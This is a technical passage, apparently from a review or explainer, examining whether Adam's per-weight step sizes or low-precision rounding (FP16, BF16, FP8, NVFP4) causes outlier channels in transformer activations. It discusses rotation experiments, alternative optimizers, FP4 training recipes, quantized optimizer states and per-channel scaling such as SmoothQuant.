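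Rounding could still influence training through the gradients, whose entries also span many orders of magnitude. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the shared-rotation model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and reversed it when writing back, so all layers computed in one set of axes while the stream used another. In the independent-rotations model, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared axes.

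Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, but the outliers appeared in different places. The last column of the table describes the vectors entering the MLPs, the parts of each layer that apply an activation function to every entry.

| Model | Heavy tails in the stream | Heavy tails at the MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | yes | yes |
| One shared rotation | no | yes, about as heavy |
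| Independent rotations | no | slight, mostly in early layers |

The equal losses show that a transformer does not need outliers on the residual stream's axes to train well. The last model also has almost no heavy tails, which suggests that each layer is only weakly biased toward its own axes, and that these biases add up to large outliers only when many layers share the same axes.

### What the location of the outliers rules out

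Elhage and colleagues regard the shared-rotation result as strong evidence against the rounding hypothesis. It does count heavily against the version about rounding in sums, because the network added each layer's output to the residual stream in the stream's own axes, and no outliers formed along those axes.

But a network rounds numbers in other places too. If the hardware multiplies 16-bit numbers, it rounds the rotated vector as it enters a layer, along with the weights that multiply it, in the same axes where the outliers formed. Adam also works in these axes, because it updates those weights one by one. The location of the heavy tails therefore can't distinguish the effect of Adam from that of rounding matrix inputs, weights or weight gradients. The model with independent rotations can't either, because neither effect could build up across layers that share no axes.

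Rotating the trained model provides a better argument against input rounding as the cause. The rotation changed the axes in which the hardware rounded every input and weight, but the loss barely changed, so training had almost nothing to gain from one set of axes over another. Mixed-precision software also normally computes gradients as though the conversion to 16 bits changed nothing, so the gradients contain no direct information about which axes round better. Neither argument rules out some effect from errors in the gradients themselves.

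Elhage and colleagues call their case against rounding strong but "not completely airtight". It covers 16- and 32-bit arithmetic and does not settle what happens in 8 or 4 bits, where rounding errors are larger. The typical relative error of E4M3, an 8-bit format, is 16 times that of BF16. They suspected Adam because it was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes, but they left the direct test to others.

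### How Adam depends on the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, moves the weights a short distance against the gradient *g*:

*w* ← *w* − η*g*

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that SGD treats all directions alike. If *R* rotates the weights *w*, the gradient *g* becomes *Rg*. The learning rate η sets the length of the step, so the new weights are *Rw* − η*Rg* = *R*(*w* − η*g*), which is the original result in rotated coordinates. Adding momentum, a running average of past gradients, does not change this.

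Adam keeps two running averages for every weight:

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η*m* / (√*v* + ε)

The full algorithm also corrects *m* and *v* for starting at zero. Adam computes the square in the second line, and the square root and division in the third, separately for each entry. The constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Each weight therefore gets its own step size, with relatively large steps for weights whose gradients are usually small.

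At the first step, *m* equals *g* and √*v* equals its magnitude, so Adam moves every weight by η and uses only the sign of its gradient. If two weights have gradient (3, 1), SGD moves them in proportion to 3 and 1, whichever axes it uses, while Adam moves each by η, against the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes roughly (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again moves against (1, 1) in the new coordinates. In the original coordinates, this step lies along (1, 0), so the same gradient produces a different update when the axes change.

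Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that squaring a vector's entries does not commute with rotation. Adam's update does commute with reordering the entries and flipping their signs. A simple quantizer with one scale has the same symmetries, so Adam and rounding favour the same coordinates in the algebraic sense. Symmetry arguments therefore cannot distinguish between them, and only an experiment that changes one while holding the other fixed can.

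Adam also trains somewhat faster in the usual coordinates. Maes and colleagues rotated the gradients before passing them to Adam, then rotated its updates back, without rotating the network itself. When the rotation mixed all the parameters, training slowed by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for a small image transformer.

Training did not slow when the rotation mixed only weights that feed the same output neuron. In a matrix that reads from the residual stream, each of those weights multiplies a different coordinate of the stream, so Adam's speed advantage there does not depend on the stream's axes. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which the rotated models had equal losses.

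### Changing only the optimizer

If Adam causes the outliers, they should disappear when another optimizer trains the same network. Kaul, Ma and colleagues tested this in *From Attention to Activation* (2025) by training a series of GPT-2 models. Raw kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which also divides by a running average of squared gradients. With SGD it was about 3, the value for a Gaussian.

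SGD also learned more slowly and finished with the worst perplexity. Better models tend to have more outliers, so a model might lack them only because it was poorly trained. A 2024 comparison controlled for this by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories until SGD with momentum matched Adam's loss, which took about 16 times as many steps. Excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD.

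Kaul and colleagues then trained with OrthoAdam, an optimizer that multiplies the gradients by orthogonal matrices, computes Adam's adaptive steps in the new coordinates and transforms them back. The weights and activations stay in their usual coordinates, so the hardware rounds them as before. If that rounding had caused the outliers, they should have remained, but they disappeared with no loss of performance.

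The main result, a fall in raw kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1, came from using OrthoAdam together with a change that lets an attention head ignore every token. That change alone did not remove the outliers.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar effect with SOAP, an optimizer that chooses its axes from gradient statistics, runs Adam along them and transforms the result back. Every run of the 125-million-parameter model used the same mixture of FP16 and FP32, so the comparison held the arithmetic fixed.

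They measured kurtosis differently. For each channel they took the root-mean-square size over many inputs, then computed kurtosis across these sizes without subtracting their mean. The result is 1 when all channels are equally large and *d* when one channel dominates completely. In a standard model, replacing Adam with SOAP lowered this kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. Perplexity also improved, from 15.40 to 14.80, so the lower kurtosis was not a sign of worse learning.

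He and colleagues also kept Adam but weakened its per-weight adaptation. When ε is large compared with √*v*, it dominates the denominator and the weights receive more similar step sizes. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, and lowering the learning rate also reduced it. The outliers therefore shrink as per-weight adaptation weakens, which would be hard to explain if rounding in the forward pass produced them.

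### Comparing Adam with numerical noise

Singh's experiments allow a more direct comparison between the size of Adam's effect and that of small numerical errors. They rotate the query and key matrices inside the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which tokens influence one another. A head computes its scores from the product *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K of these matrices. If *A* is a rotation, replacing them with *AW*_Q and *AW*_K leaves the product unchanged, because *A*ᵀ*A* is the identity.

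Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47, using the same data in the same order for both networks in a pair. In a rotated pair, the networks started with the same function but different coordinates inside their attention heads. In a noise pair, they had the same coordinates, but Singh added a perturbation of 10⁻⁷ to one network's weights. That is close to the relative spacing of FP32 numbers, so the noise pairs show how far small numerical errors alone can drive two runs apart.

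With Adam, the rotated pairs separated at the first step, when their outputs differed by four orders of magnitude more than those of the noise pairs. By the end of training, the products *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K were 56% apart. Rotated pairs stayed as close as noise pairs with SGD, and also with a version of Adam that uses one shared step size for all weights. The separation therefore comes from giving each weight its own step size, not from adaptive step sizes in general.

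The experiment does not measure outliers, and its rotations act within heads instead of on the residual stream. It is also more informative about 32-bit arithmetic than about BF16, whose relative error is 65,536 times larger. In a noisier version of training, Adam's first-step separation was only 39 times that of a noise pair with a perturbation 100 times stronger. Rounding weights to BF16 could conceivably move two networks as far apart in a single step. OrthoAdam and SOAP are therefore stronger evidence against 16-bit rounding as the cause, because they removed or reduced the outliers without changing how the network rounds.

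### Normalization and embeddings

Adam does not produce large outliers in every architecture. A transformer designed by He and colleagues omits the usual normalization layers and stays stable by scaling down each layer's output and controlling the size of the attention scores. When trained with Adam at 7 billion parameters, it reached the same loss as a standard model, and its peak kurtosis stayed below 10, compared with more than 600 for the standard model. Simplifying the normalization was not enough, since the standard design developed outliers even without learned gains.

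Part of the explanation may be that some layers represent different tokens with very similar vectors. Let *X* be a matrix of activations with *n* rows for tokens and *d* columns for channels, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. If *K* is the kurtosis of the channel sizes, He and colleagues show that

*n*²*d* · *K* + Σ (*X*ᵀ*X*)ᵢⱼ² = Σ (*XX*ᵀ)ₐᵦ²

where the sum on the left runs over pairs of different channels and the sum on the right over all pairs of tokens. The right side grows as the tokens become more alike, so one of the terms on the left must grow too. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the layer where the average correlation between tokens passed 0.8.

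Rotating the channels does not change *XX*ᵀ, but it can move weight between the two terms on the left of the identity. Similar tokens therefore make high kurtosis possible without determining whether the large direction lies on an axis. Something else has to favour the axes, as the Adam optimizer does.

The outliers may help models rescale activations, but this would explain their size better than their position in individual channels. *LLM.int8()* showed that trained models rely on the outliers, and *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they help with rescaling. Normalization divides a vector by its overall size, so one enormous entry shrinks all the others. Models with a learned gate after normalization, which can do the rescaling directly, kept their activations small throughout training. But a large component in any direction would shrink the others equally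 well, even if it were spread across many channels.

Replacing Adam may not be enough to prevent outliers, however. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Muon, an optimizer that updates each matrix as a whole. Muon decomposes the averaged gradient as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ and keeps only *UV*ᵀ, so rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way. Models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, had an excess kurtosis of 1,818.56 with Adam and 1,575.12 with Muon.

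The Muon model still used Adam for its embeddings, the vectors that start the residual stream. A run that also used Muon for the embeddings had an excess kurtosis of 361. The outliers disappeared only when Park and colleagues combined Muon with two changes to the architecture. They gave each normalization layer a single gain and placed a learned matrix after the embeddings to mix the coordinates. This combination reduced excess kurtosis to 0.04.

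| Experiment | Change | Measure | With Adam | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaul and colleagues | SGD | raw kurtosis (Gaussian: 3) | 140 | about 3 |
| He and colleagues | SOAP | kurtosis of channel sizes (minimum: 1) | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Park and colleagues | Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | excess kurtosis (Gaussian: 0) | 1,818.56 | 1,575.12 |
| Park and colleagues | Muon, single gains and mixed embeddings | excess kurtosis (Gaussian: 0) | 1,818.56 | 0.04 |

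These results still support Adam as the main cause of the outliers. Earlier experiments found that Adam produces them even when normalization has a single gain. But Park and colleagues show that per-channel gains and Adam-trained embeddings can sustain them when Muon replaces Adam in the rest of the network. Either architectural change lowered kurtosis substantially when added to Muon, but neither kept it near zero throughout training.

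Changing the optimizer may not remove outliers that have already formed. In *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026), image models trained with Adam kept large outliers when fine-tuned with Muon. Outliers were also more severe in models with more extensive pretraining, though those models differed in other ways too. These measurements come from inside the MLPs, where the activation function already gives the axes a special role, so they are weaker evidence about the residual stream.

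Large outliers are only one way features might favour the axes. The weak alignment that de Varda and colleagues found between the coordinates of different models was not confined to a few very large entries, and it grew during training. In five sizes of the Pythia language model, the advantage of native axes over random ones averaged a statistically insignificant 0.003 at initialization and 0.014 at the end of training. Most of the increase came after about 60 billion tokens.

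De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam's separate step size for each parameter could align ordinary features with the axes of the residual stream. A coordinate might come to receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons and so respond to the same things they do. The researchers did not test this by training models with other optimizers, so the evidence that Adam creates outlier channels is much stronger than the evidence that it aligns ordinary features with the axes.

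## Does training in FP16, FP8 or FP4 change which coordinates grow large?

The Adam optimizer explains most of the outlier channels in models trained with 16- and 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding changes an ordinary value by less than half a percent. In FP4 the typical relative error is about 11%, and values far smaller than the largest in their block round to zero. A rounding effect too weak to notice at 16 bits could therefore matter at 4 bits. Whether it does depends partly on which numbers the training software rounds and how the errors propagate to the gradients.

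### Which numbers a training step rounds

Let *X* hold a layer's inputs, with one row per token and one column per coordinate, and let *W* hold its weights. Each training step needs three matrix multiplications:

*Y* = *XW*ᵀ

d*X* = d*Y* · *W*

d*W* = d*Y*ᵀ · *X*

A linear layer's forward pass uses one matrix multiplication to compute the output *Y*. The backward pass uses two more to compute the gradients for the layer's inputs and weights from d*Y*, the gradient of the loss with respect to *Y*. Each multiplication has two input matrices, so there are six to round. *TetraJet-v2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rounds all six to NVFP4 in every linear layer. NVIDIA's more conservative recipe leaves attention, the embeddings, the output head and the last four layers in higher precision, according to *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

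Even methods that round all six matrices keep a master copy of the weights in high precision and make a new rounded copy at each step. A single update is usually much smaller than the gap between adjacent FP4 values, so an FP4 weight would rarely change if the optimizer updated it directly. Adam's running averages normally stay in 16 or 32 bits too, and the chip adds up the products within each matrix multiplication in a wider format.

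NVFP4 groups values into blocks of 16 along the dimension that the matrix multiplication sums over. The forward pass sums over coordinates, so an outlier channel makes the rounding of the other 15 coordinates in its block coarser. The weight gradient sums over tokens, so each block of *X* holds 16 tokens of a single coordinate, and an outlier channel doesn't make its neighbours' rounding coarser. NVIDIA's recipe applies a random Hadamard transform only when computing the weight gradient, so the transform mixes tokens and doesn't rotate the coordinate axes.

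Rounding the forward pass also reduces accuracy more than rounding the backward pass. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, trained a 430-million-parameter model on 12.8 billion tokens with one pass in NVFP4 and the other in BF16. Rounding only the backward pass raised the loss by 0.32–0.72%, depending on the method, while rounding only the forward pass raised it by 0.94–1.22%.

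### How rounding affects the gradients

The forward pass usually rounds to the nearest value, which minimizes each error. Many recipes use stochastic rounding for gradients. A number *x* between neighbouring values *q*₁ and *q*₂ becomes *q*₂ with probability (*x* − *q*₁)/(*q*₂ − *q*₁) and *q*₁ otherwise. In FP4, 4.5 becomes 6 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, so the average is still 4.5. Rounding to the nearest would always give 4, and an error that always has the same sign can build up over thousands of steps.

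Stochastic rounding also stops the average result from depending on the axes. If the average of the rounded vector equals the original vector, rotating before or after rounding gives the same average. Only the noise around that average still depends on the axes.

Rounding to the nearest representable value is a step function. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so using the exact derivative would stop the network from learning. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, treats the slope as 1. The software computes the gradient at the rounded weights and applies it to the master weights.

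This approximation removes much of the pressure to avoid rounding error. Suppose rounding adds an error to an activation vector *x*, with zero mean and covariance matrix *C*(*x*). If *H*(*x*) is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss *L*, the average loss is approximately

*L*(*x*) + ½ tr(*C*(*x*) *H*(*x*))

An exact gradient would include the effect of *x* on *C*, and so would penalize an activation for being large enough to make its neighbours round less accurately. The straight-through estimator treats *C* as fixed. The remaining gradient can reduce *H*, which makes the network less sensitive to errors in poorly rounded coordinates, but it does not push activations towards values that round well. Errors from rounding to the nearest value aren't truly random, so the formula is only a guide, but it still weakens the case that block scales would push features away from the axes.

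The straight-through estimator can also keep weights from settling. Kim and colleagues give an example with a single weight *w*, a loss of (*w* − ¼)² and rounding to the nearest whole number. The weight starts at *w* = ½, which rounds up to 1. The gradient at 1 is 1.5, so with learning rate η the weight falls by 1.5η. It now rounds to 0, where the gradient is −0.5, so three upward steps of 0.5η return it to ½ and the cycle repeats. The average loss is 3/16, three times what it would be if the rounded weight stayed at 0, and lowering the learning rate does not reduce it.

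The weight in this example ends up beside the threshold between two rounded values. Chen and colleagues found the same thing in a 150-million-parameter language model, where a growing share of weights lay close to such thresholds as training progressed. Their method resets each oscillating weight to its current rounded value, which leaves the rounded network unchanged and means the weight can settle away from the threshold. Together with better gradient estimates and outlier control, it narrowed the gap to BF16 by an average of 51.3%.

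FP4 training therefore leaves a trace of the number grid in where each master weight lies between two neighbouring grid values. But features could have the same directions with or without this trace.

### FP16 against BF16

The clearest evidence that training precision can change a model's activations comes from a comparison of two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained 6-billion-parameter transformers with the same architecture from scratch in each format and compared them after 75,000 steps. They then converted each model's weights and activations to INT8 to test how well it tolerated coarse rounding.

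The FP16 models were harder to convert. In one example layer, rounding the attention inputs to 8 bits caused 6.9 times as much error as in the BF16 model. The gains of the preceding normalization layer also had twice the standard deviation, and the attention weights had four times the spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch a vector). Most other layers differed in the same direction.

Only some of these differences concern the coordinate axes. Rotating a layer's inputs leaves the spectral norm of its weights unchanged, so the fourfold increase shows that the weights grew but not that they grew more along particular coordinates. The 8-bit error depends on the axes, but it also grows when all activations grow together, and the FP16 activations had a larger standard deviation. The normalization gains are the most direct evidence, because each multiplies a single coordinate.

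Ordinary rounding error is an unlikely cause. FP16 has three more mantissa bits than BF16, so its relative error is eight times smaller. If coarser rounding made coordinates grow, the BF16 models should have had the larger activations. Ahmadian and colleagues instead suspect numerical instability from FP16's narrower range. Its smallest positive value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything less than half of that underflows to zero. BF16 represents numbers down to about 10⁻³⁸ at full precision.

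The runs differed in slightly more than number format. FP16 training failed to converge until Ahmadian and colleagues moved the normalization arithmetic to FP32, and they describe no such change for BF16. They also report no repeat runs with other random seeds.

They also counted outlier channels. None of the 6-billion-parameter models had any at the threshold of 6 that Dettmers and colleagues used. The table instead uses an adaptive threshold of four standard deviations above the mean of each token's activations. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training.

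| Training format | Weight decay | Average score on eight tasks | Score after INT8 conversion | Outlier channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.1 | 65.93 | 66.11 | 2 |
| FP16 | 0.1 | 64.89 | 64.40 | 2 |
| BF16 | 0.01 | 65.42 | 65.90 | 0 |
| FP16 | 0.01 | 64.91 | 63.87 | 8 |

With weaker weight decay, the FP16 model had eight outlier channels and the BF16 model had none. With stronger weight decay, both had two, but only the FP16 model lost accuracy when converted to 8 bits. A fully trained BF16 model had seven outlier channels and lost only half a point. Ahmadian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of outlier channels and how much rounding hurt accuracy, so the FP16 models' larger 8-bit error does not imply that they had more outlier channels.

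Training choices unrelated to number formats had effects of similar size. In BF16 models trained without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, reducing weight decay from 0.1 to 0.001 increased the accuracy lost in conversion from 0.09% to 1.36%, compared with a loss of 1.73% in the worst FP16 model.

### Where FP8 and FP4 models develop large activations

FP8 and FP4 training runs fail more easily when activations grow, so engineers have looked closely at where the growth begins. One source is SwiGLU, the activation function in the MLPs of many recent transformers. For an input *x*, each entry of the MLP's internal vector is

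(*u* · *x*) × Swish(*g* · *x*), where Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Each entry has its own weight vectors *u* and *g*. Swish(*z*) is close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, so if *u* and *g* point in the same direction, the entry grows roughly with the square of the input *x*.

Dong and colleagues credit this explanation to a 2024 study of long FP8 training runs by Fishman and colleagues, who linked the alignment of *u* and *g* to prolonged training with weight decay. On this account, the format's limited range makes the resulting spikes dangerous but doesn't cause the alignment. The spikes occur in the MLP's internal vector, where SwiGLU acts entry by entry and so privileges the axes at any precision.

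Dong and colleagues tracked activation growth during NVFP4 pretraining in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ordinary attention and a 1.3-billion-parameter gated linear attention (GLA) model. The GLA model keeps a running summary of the text and uses learned gates to control how quickly it forgets that summary. In both models, the two SwiGLU weight vectors became more aligned throughout training.

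Another source in the Qwen3 model was softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. To give irrelevant tokens almost no weight, the model must make the scores differ widely. The largest score rose from about 4 to 10 during training.

In the GLA model, the most extreme values came from the gates. If a gate receives the number *z*, it multiplies the stored summary by

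λ = σ(*z*)^(1/16), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

For the gate to forget almost everything at once, with λ = 0.001, σ(*z*) must be 10⁻⁴⁸, or *z* ≈ −110. Dong and colleagues observed inputs as low as about −120. The formula requires such values in both BF16 and FP4, so rounding isn't needed to explain them.

Until about step 5,000 of training, the large activations moved from channel to channel. Later they stayed in a small set of outlier channels, which Dong and colleagues call "hot channels". Chen and colleagues saw similar stability in a 370-million-parameter model, where large values at the input to one MLP appeared in the same channels across different maths problems and training checkpoints. An MLP's input comes from the residual stream, so these channels are coordinates of the stream.

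Because the channels stay in place, software can correct them cheaply. Dong and colleagues' Hot-Channel Patch selects the 9% of channels with the largest rounding errors and reuses the selection for many steps. Let Ŵ and X̂ be the rounded weights and inputs for these channels, arranged so that the exact product is *W*ᵀ*X*, and let Δ*W* = *W* − Ŵ and Δ*X* = *X* − X̂ be the errors. The patch computes

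Ŵᵀ X̂ + Ŵᵀ Δ*X* + Δ*W*ᵀ X̂ = *W*ᵀ*X* − Δ*W*ᵀ Δ*X*

so the only remaining error is the product of two small errors. The full recipe also keeps a few sensitive attention matrices in higher precision. After 60 billion tokens, it reduced the GLA model's loss gap to BF16 from 0.939% to 0.588%.

The improvement shows that much of the harmful error falls on a few coordinates, which makes the error basis-dependent noise. It does not show that NVFP4 caused those coordinates to grow.

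### Comparing 4-bit runs with BF16 runs

If 4-bit rounding creates outlier channels, a similar model trained in BF16 should have fewer or smaller ones. Dong and colleagues compare several statistics between matched NVFP4 and BF16 runs. The table gives the results for NVFP4 without their patch.

| Measurement | NVFP4 compared with BF16 | Does it depend on the choice of axes? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activations | smaller | yes |
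| Sum of squares in MLP layers, GLA model | smaller | no |
| Sum of squares in the MLP gate, Qwen3 model | much larger | no |
| Share of activations that NVFP4 rounds to zero | larger in several layers | yes |
| Overlap between output-head vectors | smaller | no |

The largest activations were smaller under NVFP4 than under BF16, which is evidence against the idea that the format makes outlier channels grow. Dong and colleagues suggest that clipping and underflow made them smaller. Clipping can explain little of the reduction, because NVFP4 fits the scale to the largest entry in each block, and rounding that scale to E4M3 can reduce the entry by only about 6%. With the patch, the largest activations were closer to their BF16 sizes.

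If a network trained in NVFP4 had learned to arrange its activations to suit the format, fewer of them should round to zero than in a network trained in BF16. In several layers a larger share did, and in one Qwen3 layer the share passed 20%. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model adapts, because rounding error rose early in training and fell late. But they show that fall only for NVFP4 training, so it could also have happened because activations ordinarily settle as the learning rate drops.

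The overlap result is the most suggestive of shaping. The output head has one vector per token in the vocabulary. With each vector *uᵢ* scaled to unit length, the overlap is

Σ (*uᵢ* · *uⱼ*)², summed over pairs of different tokens

Overlap rose quickly in BF16 and stayed lower in NVFP4. Dong and colleagues propose that coarse rounding favours vectors that are closer to perpendicular, because it prevents the network from making the fine adjustments needed to manage interference between overlapping vectors.

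The recipe keeps the output head in higher precision, which weakens their explanation, because any pressure from rounding would have to come through the layers that feed the head. We also can't infer from the result whether the vectors align with the axes, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every inner product *uᵢ* · *uⱼ* unchanged. If the effect is real, 4-bit training changed the angles between the vectors, but it may not have moved any of them closer to a coordinate axis.

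The Qwen3 comparison may be unreliable. After 40 billion tokens, the BF16 model averaged 32.1% on a set of benchmarks, while the patched NVFP4 model averaged 38.5%. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much, so something else may have hurt the BF16 run. The corresponding GLA scores, 57.5% for BF16 and 57.3% for NVFP4, are more plausible.

Dong and colleagues do not report whether the same channels became outliers in BF16. That comparison would best show whether the number format influences which channels become outliers or whether the differences are noise. A fair test would start the low-precision and BF16 runs from the same initial weights and use the same data in the same order. It would also need a second BF16 run with a tiny perturbation, because small numerical differences alone might move the outliers to other channels.

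Block scales might also leave a pattern within a single model. Outlier channels do less damage when they share a block, so if training responds to block scales, the outliers should cluster in the same blocks of 16. Adam's updates don't depend on the order of the coordinates, so Adam alone gives no reason to expect this clustering. If 20 outliers were placed at random among 2,048 coordinates, only about 1.4 pairs would share a block on average, so even moderate clustering would be noticeable.

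Architecture can change activation outliers even when precision stays the same. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, trained two 24-layer transformers in BF16. The ordinary transformer developed heavy-tailed activations, while the activations of the one without residual connections stayed close to Gaussian. The second model also needed a special initialization and an optimizer that updates whole matrices, so the residual connections may not be the only cause of the difference.

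Ji and colleagues explain that residual connections can let heavy tails persist because they copy each coordinate directly into the same position in the next layer. In a layer without a residual connection, each output coordinate is a weighted sum of many inputs. If the inputs are roughly independent and no weight dominates, excess kurtosis shrinks by a factor of about *d*, the number of coordinates. This explanation agrees with Elhage and colleagues' finding that large outliers form only when many layers share the same axes.

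### Rounding the optimizer's running averages

FP4 recipes usually leave Adam's running averages in high precision, so they reveal little about what happens when those averages are coarse. An experiment on sparse autoencoders does test this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that interpretability researchers fit to a language model's activations. It learns a dictionary of features and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. The interpretability company Goodfire published the experiment, by chanind-goodfire, in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*

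The main comparison trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on one layer of the Gemma-2-2b language model, using eleven precision settings and 500 million tokens per autoencoder. Training excluded the start of every sequence, where activation vectors are about 14 times longer than usual. The test measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed these excluded vectors.

| What the software rounded | Error on sequence-start tokens, relative to FP32 |
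|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications to FP8 | 0.98–1.05 |
| Weights to BF16 | 0.99 |
| Weights and Adam's averages to BF16 | 1.22 |
| Weights to BF16, Adam's averages to INT8 | 23.5 |
| Weights to BF16, Adam's averages to 4-bit integers | 24.4 |
| Weights to BF16, Adam's averages to FP8 | 65.7 |
| Weights to BF16, Adam's averages to INT8 with stochastic rounding | 2.1 |

The FP8 multiplications barely raised the error, while 8-bit running averages raised it at least 23-fold unless the software used stochastic rounding. Results with averages of 16 bits or more come from one run each, and the others from three. On another excluded class of tokens, whose activations were smaller than usual, the error in every setting stayed between 0.94 and 1.24 times the FP32 error, so unfamiliar inputs were a problem only when their activations were also large.

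A standard benchmark, which trains simple classifiers on the features to detect 113 properties of text, did not reveal the damage. On the main autoencoder design, using INT8 averages changed the score by less than rerunning FP32 training with another random seed did. Checking only average performance could miss a similar effect in language models.

Adam's equations offer a possible reason why rounding its averages does so much harm. The average of squared gradients, *v*, determines the step size for each weight. With β₂ = 0.999, as in this experiment, *v* should fall by 0.1% at each step when the gradient is zero. Neighbouring E4M3 values are 6–12% apart, so rounding to the nearest restores the old value every time. *v* can rise only when a squared gradient exceeds roughly 30 to 60 times *v*. In BF16, *v* also fails to fall, but a squared gradient three to five times as large as *v* is enough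 to raise it, so *v* stays much closer to its correct value. Stochastic rounding lets *v* change in either direction by the right amount on average. The failure of *v* to update correctly cannot be the whole explanation, because 4-bit averages did barely worse than INT8 ones.

Another autoencoder design, which learns a threshold below which each feature stays off, provides more direct evidence of disrupted updates. chanind-goodfire reports that the thresholds moved about one-thirteenth as far per step with 8-bit averages as with full-precision ones, though this measurement comes from one short run. In longer runs, the autoencoder used about 70 features per token with 8-bit averages and 17 with full-precision ones.

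These measurements don't show whether rounding creates privileged coordinates, because an autoencoder's features are the entries of its hidden vector, which the activation function privileges at any precision. But the results suggest that precision could matter more through its effect on Adam than through its effect on the matrix multiplications. Adam chooses a separate step size for each weight, which is the best explanation for outlier channels in language models, and errors in Adam's averages change those step sizes.

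Underflow in FP16 could also have an effect through Adam. Suppose a weight's gradient is steady at 2 × 10⁻⁸, which FP16 rounds to zero. With SGD the rounding would hardly matter, because such a small gradient barely moves the weight. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, so with ε = 10⁻⁸ the weight should take about two-thirds of a full step, which underflow reduces to zero. Engineers often prevent this by multiplying the loss by a large constant before computing gradients, but Ahmadian and colleagues do not say whether they did.

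Rounded gradients can affect Adam even when its averages stay in high precision. If stochastic rounding adds noise with variance *s*² to a steady gradient *g*, Adam's average of squared gradients, *v*, settles near *g*² + *s*² instead of *g*², and the weight takes shorter steps. The effect varies by weight, so it could in principle favour some coordinates over others. But an outlier channel would not directly slow its neighbours this way, because each input coordinate has its own scales in the multiplication that produces the weight gradients.

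## Do per-channel scales create special coordinates or record existing ones?

Giving each coordinate its own scale stops an outlier channel from making the rounding of other channels coarser. It also attaches a number to every axis, which might seem to privilege the axes more directly than rounding does. Whether these scales can affect what a network learns depends on whether engineers compute them after training, recompute them at each training step, or train them with the weights.

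### Where a scale can go

The 8-bit method in *LLM.int8()* uses vector-wise quantization for all but the outlier channels. Let *X* hold the activations, with one row per token and one column per input coordinate, and let *W* hold the weights, with one row per input coordinate and one column per output. Ahmadian and colleagues write the method as

*XW* ≈ *s*_x ⊙ (*X*_Q *W*_Q) ⊙ *s*_w

where *X*_Q and *W*_Q contain only integers. The vector *s*_x has one scale per token and multiplies the rows of the result, while *s*_w has one scale per output and multiplies the columns. For token *i* and output *j*, this means

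(*XW*)(*i*, *j*) ≈ *s*_x(*i*) · *s*_w(*j*) · Σ *X*_Q(*i*, *k*) *W*_Q(*k*, *j*), summed over input coordinates *k*

Neither scale depends on *k*, so the chip can add up the integer products and apply both scales once at the end. If each input coordinate had its own scale *c*(*k*), the sum would become

Σ *c*(*k*) · *X*_Q(*i*, *k*) *W*_Q(*k*, *j*)

and *c*(*k*) could not move outside it, because it differs from term to term. The chip would have to rescale every product before adding it. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, explain that fast integer hardware can't insert such slower operations into its sequence of multiplications. Activations therefore normally get one scale per token, and weights one per output channel.

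This restriction lowers accuracy in models with outlier channels. In simulations that ignored the hardware limit, Xiao and colleagues rounded the activations of the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B to 8 bits. Average accuracy on four tasks fell from 69.5% to 32.9% with one scale per token, but only to 69.4% with one per channel. The outliers were about 100 times larger than most activations, so with a single scale for the whole matrix, the values in an ordinary channel could occupy only two or three of the 256 levels.

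Block-scaled formats relax the rule slightly. Their scales change every 16 or 32 coordinates along the summed dimension, but no individual coordinate gets its own scale.

Under the same rule, vector-wise quantization gives each residual-stream coordinate its own weight scale only in matrices that write to the stream, because the coordinates are those matrices' outputs. A matrix that reads from the stream sums over the coordinates, so none of them gets a separate scale.

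### Moving an outlier into the weights

SmoothQuant avoids the hardware limit by rescaling the channels before rounding. It divides activation channel *j* by a positive number *s*ⱼ and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same number:

*XW* = (*X* · diag(*s*)⁻¹) (diag(*s*) · *W*)

In exact arithmetic *s*ⱼ cancels from every term, so the product doesn't change. Software can usually fold the division into the preceding normalization layer, which makes it free when the model runs. Xiao and colleagues choose

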